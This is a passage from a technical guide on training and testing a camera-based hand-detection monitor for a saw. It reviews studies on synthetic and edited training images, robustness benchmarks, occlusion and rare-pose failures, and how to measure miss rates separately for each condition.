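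ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the target error, the share of real frames that h gets wrong.
- ε_S(h) is the source error, the same share for renders.
- d(S, T) is the divergence. For any two models in the family, compare how often they disagree on renders with how often they disagree on real frames. The divergence is twice the largest such difference.
- λ is the best joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the family achieves.

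Suppose two models agree on every render but disagree on 20% of the real frames. Half the divergence between the renders and the real frames is then at least 20%. The renders can't show which model is right, so training on them may produce the wrong one.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest combined error on renders and real frames. On real frames, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on real frames at most ½ d more often than on renders, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on real frames is therefore at most its error on renders, plus ½ d, plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors on renders and real frames.

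The divergence can be estimated without labels by training a classifier to tell renders from real frames. The more easily it separates them, the larger the divergence. The estimate also needs a margin because the number of images is limited. With 500 images from each side and a very simple family of models (one with a VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, of 10), this margin adds about 2.1 to the limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit rules nothing out. Neural networks are far more flexible, so their margin would be larger.

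λ is the bigger difficulty. Suppose the rendered boards happen to look just like the grey work glove in the real frames. A model that correctly ignores the boards then misses the glove, so no single model does well on both sides and λ is large. Nothing in the renders or in unlabelled frames reveals this, because it depends on what the real frames actually show.

A few labels hardly help to estimate λ. A flexible network can fit all 20 labelled hands perfectly, whatever the true λ is. If the developer holds the 20 back and a model finds them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 13.9%, so the test can't bound λ any more tightly than that. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 independent hands, and the workshop could use those to test the monitor directly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes λ as inestimable and cites an example in which low source error and low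 divergence don't guarantee good results on the target. The work it lists on estimating λ relies on labelled target data.

A monitor with a small error could still be unsafe, because the theorem gives all mistakes equal weight. If one frame in 1,000 shows a hand in danger, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of only 0.1%.

The theorem still helps distinguish the ways synthetic images can fail. Wider variation can reduce the divergence, but wrong labels or unrealistic hands can raise λ, which more variation cannot fix. The review by Hofmeijer and colleagues describes several studies in which more variation helped more than greater realism. It also warns that nobody can be sure the variation covers the conditions the detector will encounter.

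Even a little real data often substantially improves a detector trained on synthetic images. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that the real images correct the detector's reliance on artefacts in the synthetic ones. They cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which a few real images might be enough to adjust. That would be a reason to finish training on real frames.

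### Editing part of a photograph

Generative editing keeps most of a real photograph. A typical edit has five steps:

1. Mask the hand, with a small margin around it.
2. Write a prompt, such as "a cut-resistant glove on this hand".
3. Let the model regenerate the masked region. Most such models start from random noise and remove it gradually, guided by the prompt and the surrounding picture.
4. Copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask.
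5. Keep the original box and label.

The fourth step is easy to forget. Many image-generating models first compress the picture and then reconstruct it, so pixels outside the mask change slightly as well. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) found this especially harmful for small, rare objects, whose labels can become wrong without anyone noticing. If M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, the repair is

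final image = M × generated + (1 − M) × original.

At the saw, this protects a second hand at the edge of the picture.

The label inside the mask is correct only if the model drew what the developer wanted. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) replaced ordinary objects in street scenes with unusual ones and used a second detector to check each edit. If the new object had a different outline, the program adjusted the box. If the model had redrawn the original object, the program restored the old class, and if the model had drawn nothing, the program deleted the box. The detector ran on a crop around each edit because it often missed the new object in the full picture.

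These faults affect a saw's safety monitor in different ways. An empty board labelled "hand" encourages false alarms. A bare hand where the prompt asked for a glove is still labelled correctly for training, but in a test it makes gloved hands look easier to detect than they are. An extra hand is worse because it has no label.

Automatic checking can also remove the wrong images. The detector needs training images in which a gloved hand blends into a dusty board, but a checker that can't find the hand will delete its bounding box. A person should review those cases before the program discards them.

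An edit can also change more than the prompt requested. In medical images, *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) found that adding one finding tended to change others, and that the changes were larger for findings that often occur together in the data. In images of the saw, a prompt for a cut-resistant glove might also add a thick sleeve, and the detector could then learn to rely on the sleeve instead of the glove. Limiting the mask to the hand reduces this risk. Adding a constraint during generation also reduces it, and doing so weakened the effect in the medical images.

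### Gloves, jewellery and tattoos at a real saw

*Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan, 2026) tested image editing on pictures of hands at a real saw. A fixed camera at one workstation supplied 6,507 training, 2,085 validation and 3,591 test images, of which 1,000 show gloves. For every training and test image, the researchers, who work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), used their group's editing tool to make a copy with gloves, jewellery or tattoos added to the hands. They kept the original bounding boxes.

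They trained a small real-time detector in four ways, with three random seeds each. The table gives the average scores. "Strict" is mAP@0.5:0.95, which also rewards tight boxes.

| Training images | All real hands: mAP@0.5 / strict | Real gloves: mAP@0.5 / strict |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.867 / 0.62 | 0.740 / 0.31 |
| Edited only | 0.715 / 0.44 | |
| Real and edited, then real only | 0.954 / 0.61 | 0.921 / 0.32 |
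| Real, then real and edited, then real gloves | 0.922 / 0.63 | 0.862 / 0.37 |

Edited images could not replace real ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector trained on real images missed 19% of the hands, and the one trained only on edited images missed 36%. Training on a mix of both kinds of image and finishing on real ones gave the best mAP@0.5, with gains of 0.087 on all hands and 0.181 on gloves.

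Those gains could be due to chance. Across three seeds, the p-values were 0.071 for all hands (95% interval about −0.02 to 0.19) and 0.087 for gloves (about −0.06 to 0.43), both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the effects are large relative to the variation between seeds, but that three runs are too few to confirm them. The loss from using edited images alone was much clearer (p = 0.003).

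The more serious problem is that the detectors trained for different lengths of time. The real-only detector made up to 75 passes through 6,507 images, or about 0.5 million image presentations. The best detector made up to 225 passes through 13,014 images and then 20 more through the real ones, or about 3.1 million presentations. Longer training could therefore explain some or all of the gain, and settling this would take one more run that uses the longer schedule on the real images alone.

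Gloves already appeared in 911 of the real training images (14%), so the result is about a condition that was uncommon in training, not absent. The validation images showed only bare hands, so gloves played no part in choosing which version of each detector to keep. The study also covers only one workstation, and it used 6,507 real training images, whereas the workshop has 20.

Strict scores on gloves stayed near 0.35 for the two mixed methods. At a saw, a box that is too small can delay the alarm, while one that is too large does no harm. If a hand is 18 cm long and the box covers only the half nearest the wrist, the overlap is 0.5, just enough to count as correct. The box then ends 9 cm short of the fingertips, a distance that a hand moving at two metres per second covers in 45 milliseconds.

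Bhardwaj and colleagues also used the edited copies as a test set. The real-only detector's mAP@0.5 fell by 0.473 on them, about 3.7 times the drop of 0.127 on real gloves. The comparison is not exact, because the edited set also includes jewellery and tattoos, and some of its labels may be wrong. A ready-made hand detector found a hand in 41% of the real test images but only 31% of the edited copies, and when it found a hand in both versions, the finger positions often differed. Part of that difference may come from the ready-made detector's trouble with accessories. In either case, a workshop that relied on the edited test would have greatly overestimated how much worse its detector performs on real gloves.

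### Generated spills on factory floors

Spills suit image generation better, because a factory can't spill oil on its floor for every training picture. For *SynSpill*, Baranwal, Voelker and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 pictures in three stages. An image-generating model first made clean factory scenes, using 150 real factory photographs as style references. A person then drew boxes where a leak was plausible, such as under a valve, and the model painted a spill into each box.

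Vision-language models of three sizes were tested on 100 real factory images. The hit rate is the share of spills for which the model's box overlaps the true one by at least 0.5.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 5 examples in the prompt | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 10 examples | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 15 examples | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
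| Low-rank adapters, real images | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Low-rank adapters, generated and public images | | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Two ordinary detectors trained on the generated and public images scored 0.64 and 0.67. With only 100 test images, the differences between scores of 0.64 and 0.71 are too small to show which model is better. If the scores are the share of spills detected, the models missed about three spills in ten.

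The factory test may not be fully independent of the generated images. Baranwal and colleagues had 150 factory images, 50 for prompts and 100 for testing, and they also used 150 factory images as style references. They write that they held some real images back from generation, but the matching totals suggest that the references included the test images. If so, the generated scenes copied the colours and textures of the test site. The references had no labels, so they would not have revealed where the spills were, but using them could still make the test easier than one at a new factory.

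The results tables also have no ordinary detector trained without the generated images, so they can't show what those images added for that kind of model. The best available comparison is between the last two rows above, where adding generated images went with a rise from 0.34 to 0.66 for the middle model and from 0.49 to 0.71 for the largest. The adapters trained for up to 800 steps in every case, so longer training is a less likely explanation.

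Two details make even this comparison uncertain. The paper calls the measure a hit rate in one table and mAP in the other, although the scores without training are identical in both, which suggests they are the same measure. The paper also reports using 520 of the 1,520 public images for testing and "the rest 100" for training, when 1,000 should remain, so it is unclear whether both rows used the same real images. The gains are large enough that the generated spills probably helped, but their exact contribution is unknown.

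### Edits aimed at a known shift

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used much less real data. They wanted a detector that would recognise camouflaged military vehicles, but had only 360 training photographs, covering 15 kinds of vehicle, all without camouflage. They used two editing models, Qwen and Flux, to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage (a specialised military covering). As a simple control, they laid black bars across the photographs instead. To keep training length equal, they trained every detector for about 64,800 steps, with three seeds.

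The scores are mAP@0.5:0.95, out of 100, on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. In every row except the first, a quarter of the training images were altered.

| Training images | All | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With Flux edits | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With Qwen edits | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
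| With edits from a fine-tuned Qwen | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Without camouflage, the real-only detector scored 86.6, so the Qwen edits recovered a little under half of the loss. The black bars alone gave 5.8 of the 13.1 points gained, which means much of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. The Flux edits did no better overall than the bars, so they did not justify using an editing model.

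Both models rendered multi-spectral camouflage poorly, and their edits lowered the score for it. Fine-tuning Qwen on 14 pairs of images raised the score to 76.5, or 79.8 when half the training images were edited. Stein and colleagues used the real camouflage photographs in those pairs only to fine-tune Qwen, so they did not test whether training the detector directly on those photographs would have worked better. A workshop with 14 photographs of an unusual glove should try training its detector directly on them first.

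Training only on edited images lowered the score on camouflaged vehicles to 54.9 with Qwen and 30.0 with Flux, both below the score of the detector trained only on real images. Stein and colleagues chose the one-quarter share because it did best across the test results, so the scores at that share are slightly optimistic. Removing the roughly 10% of edits with visible faults, such as a missing gun barrel, made no consistent difference.

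The vehicles in these photographs were mostly large and easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart. A hand detector has only one class, but it may miss the hand. The result is therefore good evidence that edits can prepare a detector for a known change of appearance, and weaker evidence that they reduce misses.

*Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (Marian, Kang and Buddery, 2026) reports that common realism scores often fail to predict how well a detector trained on the images will perform. *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (Acharjee, Ratul and colleagues, 2025) describes generating whole accident scenes from American injury reports and scoring them by asking a model questions about each picture. These scores measure whether the picture matches the report, but not whether training on it reduces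 missed detections. Injury reports could still help the workshop more simply, as a list of rare configurations to render or to stage with the blade removed.

### Choosing a method for each shift

The choice of method depends on what the shift changes in the image. Real photographs are preferable when people can stage the condition safely, as they can with most gloves.

| What changes | Method if photographs are impossible or too few | What to check in the new images |
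|---|---|---|
| Place, size or overlap of the hand | pasting | a visible fingertip without a label |
| Surface of the hand, such as a tattoo or dust | editing | a missing, moved or extra hand |
| Finger positions or viewpoint | rendering | impossible grips, or gloves without creases |
| Direction of the light | rendering | shadows that do not match the lamps or windows |
| A missing finger | editing or rendering | a box that no longer fits |
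| A spill on the floor | editing of real, empty frames | a label where the model drew nothing |

For each shift, the workshop can then proceed as follows:

1. Photograph at least a few real examples of the shift, and keep them apart from the final test. Without them, nobody can tell whether the synthetic images help.
2. Make about 50 synthetic images from the training sessions only, and have a person check every label. If many are wrong, change the method before making more.
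3. Train one detector with the synthetic images and one without, for the same number of steps and with several seeds. Start with a quarter synthetic images, and finish both on real frames.
4. Train a third detector with a cheap substitute, such as black bars over part of each hand.
5. Compare misses on the real examples of the shift and on ordinary hands, at thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate.

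Small numbers limit what the last step can show. Suppose the detectors trained with and without synthetic images disagree on five independent hands, and the one trained with them finds all five. If neither detector were better, a result this one-sided would occur 2 × 0.5^5, or about 6%, of the time. With six hands, it would be about 3%. Hands from the same session are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence. As with composites, the workshop should leave out synthetic images that don't clearly reduce the misses or that do no better than the black bars.

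## Testing under changes in appearance, occlusion and rare configurations

The workshop now has a trained detector and a fixed alarm threshold. It can use its two remaining sessions to measure how often the monitor misses an ordinary hand. The 60 frames contain few or no cases in which an operator wears a cut-resistant glove, pushes a board that covers the fingers, or reaches in from the far side of the blade, so each of these conditions needs its own test and its own miss rate.

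### Why one average is not enough

Suppose the detector finds 99% of bare hands and 60% of gloved hands. If gloved hands make up 2% of the test, its overall recall is

0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 60% = 98.2%.

If gloved hands make up 30% of the dangerous events in use, the recall there is

0.70 × 99% + 0.30 × 60% = 87.3%.

The same detector misses 1.8% of hands in the test and 12.7% in use. The higher rate is hard to foresee from the test result. In a test of 300 hands, only six would have gloves, and the detector would miss two or three of those and about three bare hands. These five or six misses would look like chance errors unless someone counted gloved and bare hands separately.

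The overall miss rate is the sum of w × m over all conditions, where m is the miss rate in a condition and w is that condition's share of dangerous events. Shares of working time are only a rough substitute for w, because dangerous events may be more frequent in some conditions, such as when a worker's hand slips more often in a stiff glove. A workshop that knows each m can recalculate the overall rate when more people wear gloves in winter.

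Even a correctly weighted average can hide a high miss rate in one condition. The average here is 12.7%, but the monitor has a 40% chance of missing a slip by an operator who always wears gloves. The workshop should therefore require the monitor to meet the required miss rate in every condition, and forbid sawing in any condition where it doesn't.

A test by condition could go like this:

1. Freeze the detector, the threshold and the rule for dropping the blade. A lower threshold for gloves would help only if the monitor could tell that the operator was wearing them.
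2. List the conditions from the factor table, including the combinations in the nine test cases.
3. Stage every condition that people can safely act out with the blade removed. The same person makes the same reach with and without the change, so that the recordings differ in as little else as possible.
4. Make generated probes for conditions that nobody can stage.
5. Record empty frames in each condition too, because dust and low sun can also cause false alarms.
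6. Report the hazards, misses and upper limit for each condition, and keep real and generated images apart.

The result might look like this invented example, which assumes independent trials:

| Condition | Images | Hazards | Misses | 95% upper limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand | staged | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Work glove | staged | 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Cut-resistant glove | staged | 100 | 8 | 14% |
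| Missing finger | generated | 40 | 6 | none |

Pooling the staged rows would give 9 misses in 300, or 3%, and hide the problem with cut-resistant gloves. None of the rows shows a miss rate below 1%. Showing that would take about 300 trials per row. The generated row has no upper limit because its images are not a sample of real hands. The six misses in that row are a good reason to ask a colleague with a missing finger to take part in a staged test.

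### A staged test with real hands

In *Testing Human-Hand Segmentation*, Jalayer, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test beside an industrial robot arm. They filmed one or two people working with bare hands, with gloves, with crossed or interlocked fingers, and with movements fast enough to blur the picture. For each of eight conditions, they outlined the hands in 20 frames from a fixed side camera and 20 from a camera on the operator's head.

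The same group of networks was trained separately on each of several public datasets. The table shows the side-camera results for two of them: HAGS, with 1,728 real frames that include gloves, and HADR, with 117,000 rendered frames of bare hands. The score is the intersection over union between the predicted and true hand pixels.

| Test condition | Trained on HAGS | Trained on HADR |
|---|---|---|
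| One operator, bare hands | 0.479 | 0.419 |
| One operator, gloves | 0.465 | 0.279 |
| Two operators, bare hands | 0.362 | 0.349 |
| Two operators, crossed or interlocked fingers | 0.238 | 0.148 |
| Motion blur | 0.278 | 0.239 |

Gloves lowered the score by 0.014 for the networks that had trained on gloves and by 0.140 for the others. The two datasets also differ in camera angle and other ways, so gloves in training may not explain the whole difference. Networks trained on the small real dataset scored higher in every row than those trained on the much larger rendered one, which fits the evidence that synthetic images are a poor replacement for real ones.

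Scores fell most between the networks' own datasets and the robot, before the tests introduced gloves or unusual gestures. Every set of networks scored above 0.80 on held-out images from its own dataset, but none reached 0.50 at the robot with one bare-handed operator and tools lying around. A published score from one workplace is therefore a weak guide to performance in another.

Miss rates can't be calculated from these scores. An overlap of 0.24 could mean that the networks marked about a quarter of every hand, which might be enough to stop a saw, or that they found a quarter of the hands and missed the rest. With only 20 frames per condition, all from nine videos, small differences could also be due to chance. The workshop should use the same test design but count how many hands the monitor misses.

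### What the public benchmarks measure

Staged tests take time, so a developer may want to compare pretrained detectors first. Several public benchmarks alter or replace the COCO test images for this purpose. *GramLoop* (2026) uses three of them. COCO-C applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. COCO-P applies 17 changes modelled on real conditions. COCO-O contains 6,782 new images covering six kinds of natural shift.

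*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected images from the internet that show COCO's classes in bad weather and as paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, scored an mAP of 37.4 out of 100 on COCO but averaged 16.4 on these images. It scored 25.1 on weather and 9.8 on sketches.

Of the six COCO-O categories, weather is the most relevant to a saw, though its effects only loosely resemble those of sawdust. The tattoo images show objects drawn on skin, so they won't help with tattooed hands. A workshop that compares detectors on COCO-O should look at the weather score and give little weight to the average.

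Better detectors tend to score higher on both sets, so Mao and colleagues also calculate an "effective robustness":

mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO.

The 0.45 is the slope of a line fitted to 11 classic detectors. A positive result means a detector does better on the shifted images than expected from its score on ordinary images. Replacing Faster R-CNN's feature network with a more modern one raised its result from −0.4 to 4.3. Changing the later layers made little difference.

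Real-time detectors have improved since then. *RT-DETR-World* (2026) reports a score of 34.9 on COCO-O for a small detector that accepts class names as text. A larger competitor scored 7.6 points lower on COCO-O but 3.0 points higher on ordinary COCO images, so someone choosing by the ordinary COCO score would have picked the less robust detector. Models of this type learn from large collections of captioned images. If those collections include cartoons and paintings, part of the gain comes from training on images that resemble the test images.

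Artificially corrupted images come closer to what a dirty or badly lit camera produces. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested 61 detectors and ranked them by their worst result at the middle severity, which was very low for every detector. Most corruptions caused a clear but moderate drop in performance, while some simulated motion blur and fog caused almost complete failure. Fog is unlikely in a workshop, but a slipping hand can blur the image, so every test of a saw monitor should include motion blur.

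Blur is an even greater concern for a detector trained mostly on synthetic images. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared image classifiers trained on real and generated pictures. Under motion blur, one network's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 47.6% when it had been trained on real pictures, and from 42.9% to 5.6% when it had been trained on generated ones. The paper attributes this to real photographs already containing some noise and blur, which generated ones mostly lack.

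### Does artificial damage predict real damage?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. All the networks had trained on the same clear-weather photographs. The researchers scored each network on artificially corrupted copies of such photographs and on real ones taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across the networks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

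| Artificial change | Real change | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks. This is fair on average, but not for every condition. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Performance under artificial brightness accounts for only about 7% of the variation between networks at night (0.27² = 0.073), and poor light is on the saw's list of conditions.

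A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss. Two networks could rank the same in every test and still miss five times as many objects in real darkness as in simulated darkness. Benchmarks can therefore help the workshop shortlist pretrained detectors, but they don't supply a miss rate for any row of its table. The workshop can test dim light itself by switching off a lamp.

More encouragingly, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Onion* that artificial noise disturbed the internal features of detectors that accept class names as text in much the same way as real driving photographs did. They also warn that test sets full of large, isolated objects make detectors look more robust than they are. A whole hand under an overhead camera is such an object, whereas two fingertips beside a board are small and not isolated.

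### Probing the detector with edited frames

SemProbe, a tool built by Steckhan and colleagues, tests a detector on changes that noise and blur can't produce, such as a glove on a hand. The developer loads a frame from the saw's camera, marks a region and picks a factor and level from a list, such as "hand covering, cut-resistant". An image-generating model repaints the region. The detector then processes the original and edited frames, and the tool displays any change in the detector's boxes and confidence scores. Everything runs on one consumer graphics card, so pictures of employees can stay in the building.

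In their demonstration, Steckhan and colleagues measured these changes at a threshold of 0.5:

| Edit | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-resistant glove | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Heavy sawdust | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Low light | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Motion blur on the hand | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The losses for gloves, dust and light would be alarming if they also occurred in real photographs, but the paper has no real photographs of sawdust or gloves to compare with the edits. It also doesn't report the number of images or the recall before editing, so the 0.39 loss in recall for sawdust could be a fall from 0.95 to 0.56 or from 0.60 to 0.21.

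The best available check comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who used the same tool and found that edited images overstated the loss on real gloves about 3.7-fold. Dividing Steckhan and colleagues' 0.27 by 3.7 would not give the true loss, because the detectors, edits and measures all differ. It is safer to treat the 0.27 as a reason to test on real gloves soon.

Some of the overstatement may come from faults in the edits. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the brightness edges along the border of each hand's box were on average 1.09 times as strong as in the original, so most seams were faint, but a minority were clearly stronger. The finger joints also moved by an average of 22% of the diagonal of a box around them, above the usual 5% limit for calling a pose unchanged. Part of that movement is probably measurement error, but a detector that misses such a hand may be reacting to an odd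 finger rather than to the glove.

Dust and light affect the table as well as the hand, so a realistic edit has to repaint a large area. The editing model may redraw the hand badly or leave it out, so somebody has to check that each hand the monitor "missed" is still in the image.

Probes can also miss a weakness. The edited motion blur lowered recall by only 0.01, whereas real blur lowered the score of the HAGS-trained networks in Jalayer and colleagues' test by more than 40%, and many detectors in *DetecBench* nearly failed on simulated blur. It seems more likely that the image model drew hands that were barely blurred than that Steckhan and colleagues' detector handles blur unusually well. A reassuring probe result therefore needs checking as much as an alarming one, in this case by filming someone moving a hand quickly.

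A workshop could stage all four of these conditions in an afternoon. Probes are more useful for conditions it can't easily stage, such as an injured hand, or for searching through dozens of glove colours and sleeve patterns to decide which to buy and photograph.

### How detection falls as more of the object disappears

Testers can measure occlusion as the share of the object that is hidden and plot recall against it. Standard tests often leave out heavily occluded objects. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* describes a widely used set of test pedestrians called "reasonable", which includes only people who are at least 65% visible. That rule can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car. The paper collects published results by visibility, some of which appear below. The score averages the miss rate over nine settings, from one false alarm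 in 100 images to one per image.

| Detector | At least 90% visible | 65–90% visible | Less than 65% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | 7.3% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| APD (2020) | 5.8% | 8.3% | 46.6% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |

Moderate occlusion raised these detectors' miss rate by about two or three percentage points, and under heavy occlusion they missed nearly half the people. F2DNet, a 2022 detector, missed 32.6% under heavy occlusion.

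Three occlusion bands are too coarse to show where detection begins to fall. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) sorted 820 people into ten bands, from fully visible to 99% hidden, and tested seven detectors trained on COCO. For most detectors, the number of people found began to drop clearly once more than half the body was hidden, but for RetinaNet the drop began at about 30%.

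Two fast detectors appeared to cope better, finding most people up to about 60% occlusion, but they produced roughly 100 times as many false detections as Faster R-CNN. In one picture, Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, including the right one with a confidence of 88%. One of the fast detectors returned 84 boxes and gave the right one a confidence of 22%. Most of its apparent advantage would disappear at a threshold high enough to keep false alarms tolerable for a saw operator, so an occlusion curve has to use the monitor's actual alarm threshold.

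*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) measures the effect of occlusion in finer steps on a related task, estimating which way an object faces. The experiment covered a growing part of each object's bounding box with a black rectangle and counted the estimates within 30 degrees of the true orientation.

| Share of the box covered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
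| 0% | 79.8% |
| 40% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 20.4% |

The curve has the same shape as the pedestrian results, nearly flat at first and then steep, although these figures are not detection rates. A test that stops at 40% occlusion would miss the steep part. Where the drop occurs depends on the covering and on how the tester measures it. On a benchmark with other kinds of occlusion, the same model still got 63.0% right when objects were 60–80% hidden.

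Which part of the body is hidden may also matter. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) compared the miss rates of eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, joint by joint. At a threshold of 0.5, ALFNet missed 43.9% of people overall. Its miss rate was 31.7 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 14.5 points for the left wrist and only 4.4 for the left eye. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 8.1% overall and showed the same pattern, with differences of 8.8 points for the ankle and 5.2 for the wrist.

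This doesn't prove that detectors rely on ankles, because a person whose ankles are hidden is often behind a parked car that also hides the knees and hips. To separate the effect of which part is hidden from the effect of how much is hidden, a tester would have to hide different parts while keeping the hidden share equal. At the saw, that means covering the fingers in one trial and an equal area of the palm in another.

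Hands can hide parts of themselves. *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (2026) tested two ready-made hand detectors on 347 frames of someone picking up and placing objects, filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint. One detector found the left hand in 62.8% of the frames and the other in 67.7%, and most of the occlusion came from the hand itself. Similarly, when a fist is seen from above, the knuckles hide the fingers.

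A workshop can measure its own curve with little equipment. One person holds a hand still on the table while another photographs it, lays a board over part of it and photographs it again. The hidden share is

1 − visible area in the second picture / visible area in the first.

Repeating this at roughly 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, with several people, gloves and boards, gives the recall at each level. The boards should be oriented as they are during real cuts.

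The tester should also check where the detector put its box. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) studied three detectors looking for a particular can among other objects. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of their confident boxes were on the right can. One detector's confidence had no correlation with how much of the can was visible, and the other two had correlations of 0.45 and 0.25. At the saw, a box on a knot in the board would also drop the blade, and a test that ignored the box's position would record that as a detected hand. The monitor might then fail to react to a hand on a board without the knot.

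### Familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements

Two older experiments made rare configurations a well-known problem. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an elephant out of one photograph and moved it around a picture of a living room. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also sometimes caused the detector to stop detecting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room. These examples are striking, but they do not show how often such failures occur.

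In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of ordinary objects, such as a school bus, in random poses and showed them to an image classifier. The classifier gave the wrong label for 97% of the poses. YOLOv3, a popular detector at the time, also failed on 75.5% of those misclassified poses.

Newer detectors still have this weakness. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors, including the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR, on altered COCO photographs. For one set of tests, they cut out a single object, filled the hole with plausible background, and put the object back at a different angle, size or position. The table gives averages over the five detectors at a threshold of 0.25.

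| Change to the object | Change in number of misses | AP relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated | +93.5% | 57% |
| Made smaller | +106.2% | 81% |
| Made larger | −8.5% | 105% |

Moving the object without turning or resizing it did less harm, leaving 94% of the AP.

Placing single objects in entirely new scenes increased misses by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. These increases are relative. YOLO26 had 159% more misses, so a miss rate of 5% would rise to about 13%.

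The AP hardly reflected this. YOLO26 kept 93% of its AP in the new scenes, and Faster R-CNN kept 89% even though its misses more than tripled. False detections fell at the same time, which partly offset the misses in the score, but in a safety monitor fewer false detections don't make up for more misses.

Lowering the threshold would probably not recover most of these objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that the detectors often produced no usable box, as Detector B did for one of its ten hands. Rare configurations are therefore harder to handle than an appearance shift that only lowers confidence scores.

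Pasting could have caused some of the misses, since a cut-out in a new scene has a seam and the wrong lighting. To check this, Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the objects in unaltered photographs by how often each kind occurs in that kind of scene. The detectors again did best in the middle of the range and worse at both ends. Editing therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, although this check doesn't show how much of the 90% to 227% is real.

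Training detectors on altered images improved their results on both altered and original test images. This supports rotating some of the cut-out hands in the workshop's composites to imitate a reach from the far side.

Common poses can be hard to detect, as well as rare ones. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that pedestrian detectors were worse at finding people with straight elbows, although about three-quarters of the people in their photographs had them. The detectors also did worse on people seen from the side, who made up 31% of the total and are often crossing the road. A workshop that tests only the poses it considers strange could overlook a common one that its detector handles poorly. The staged reaches should therefore include ordinary grips from every side of the table, along with the rare ones.

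### When the same generator makes the training and test images

Suppose the workshop edits gloves onto the hands in its training images, retrains the detector, and tests it on other frames edited with the same tool. The score will almost certainly rise, but that is weak evidence that the detector will work on real gloves. The image model may always draw gloves with smooth fabric and a slightly sharp outline, and the detector can learn to recognise those signs in both training and test images. If the model never draws a torn cuff or a crease across the palm, neither set will contain one, and the test will miss any failures on gloves that have them.

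Testing a monitor on composites from the same generator that made its training images is circular because the generator's mistakes appear in both sets. Making more images doesn't help, nor does keeping the original photographs in separate sets. Using a different generator for the test images would remove some shared mistakes, but two generators trained on similar photographs may still produce the same kind of clean, intact glove.

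Rendered images have the same problem. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) reports an mAP@0.5 of 100% on a synthetic dataset for a detector that looks for feet and loose parts near a mobile robot. Its recall for bolts was 92%, so it missed some bolts even on these images. The paper also shows correct detections in real pictures, including one of a human foot. These examples show that the detector can work on real images, but neither they nor the synthetic score can establish how often it would miss objects there.

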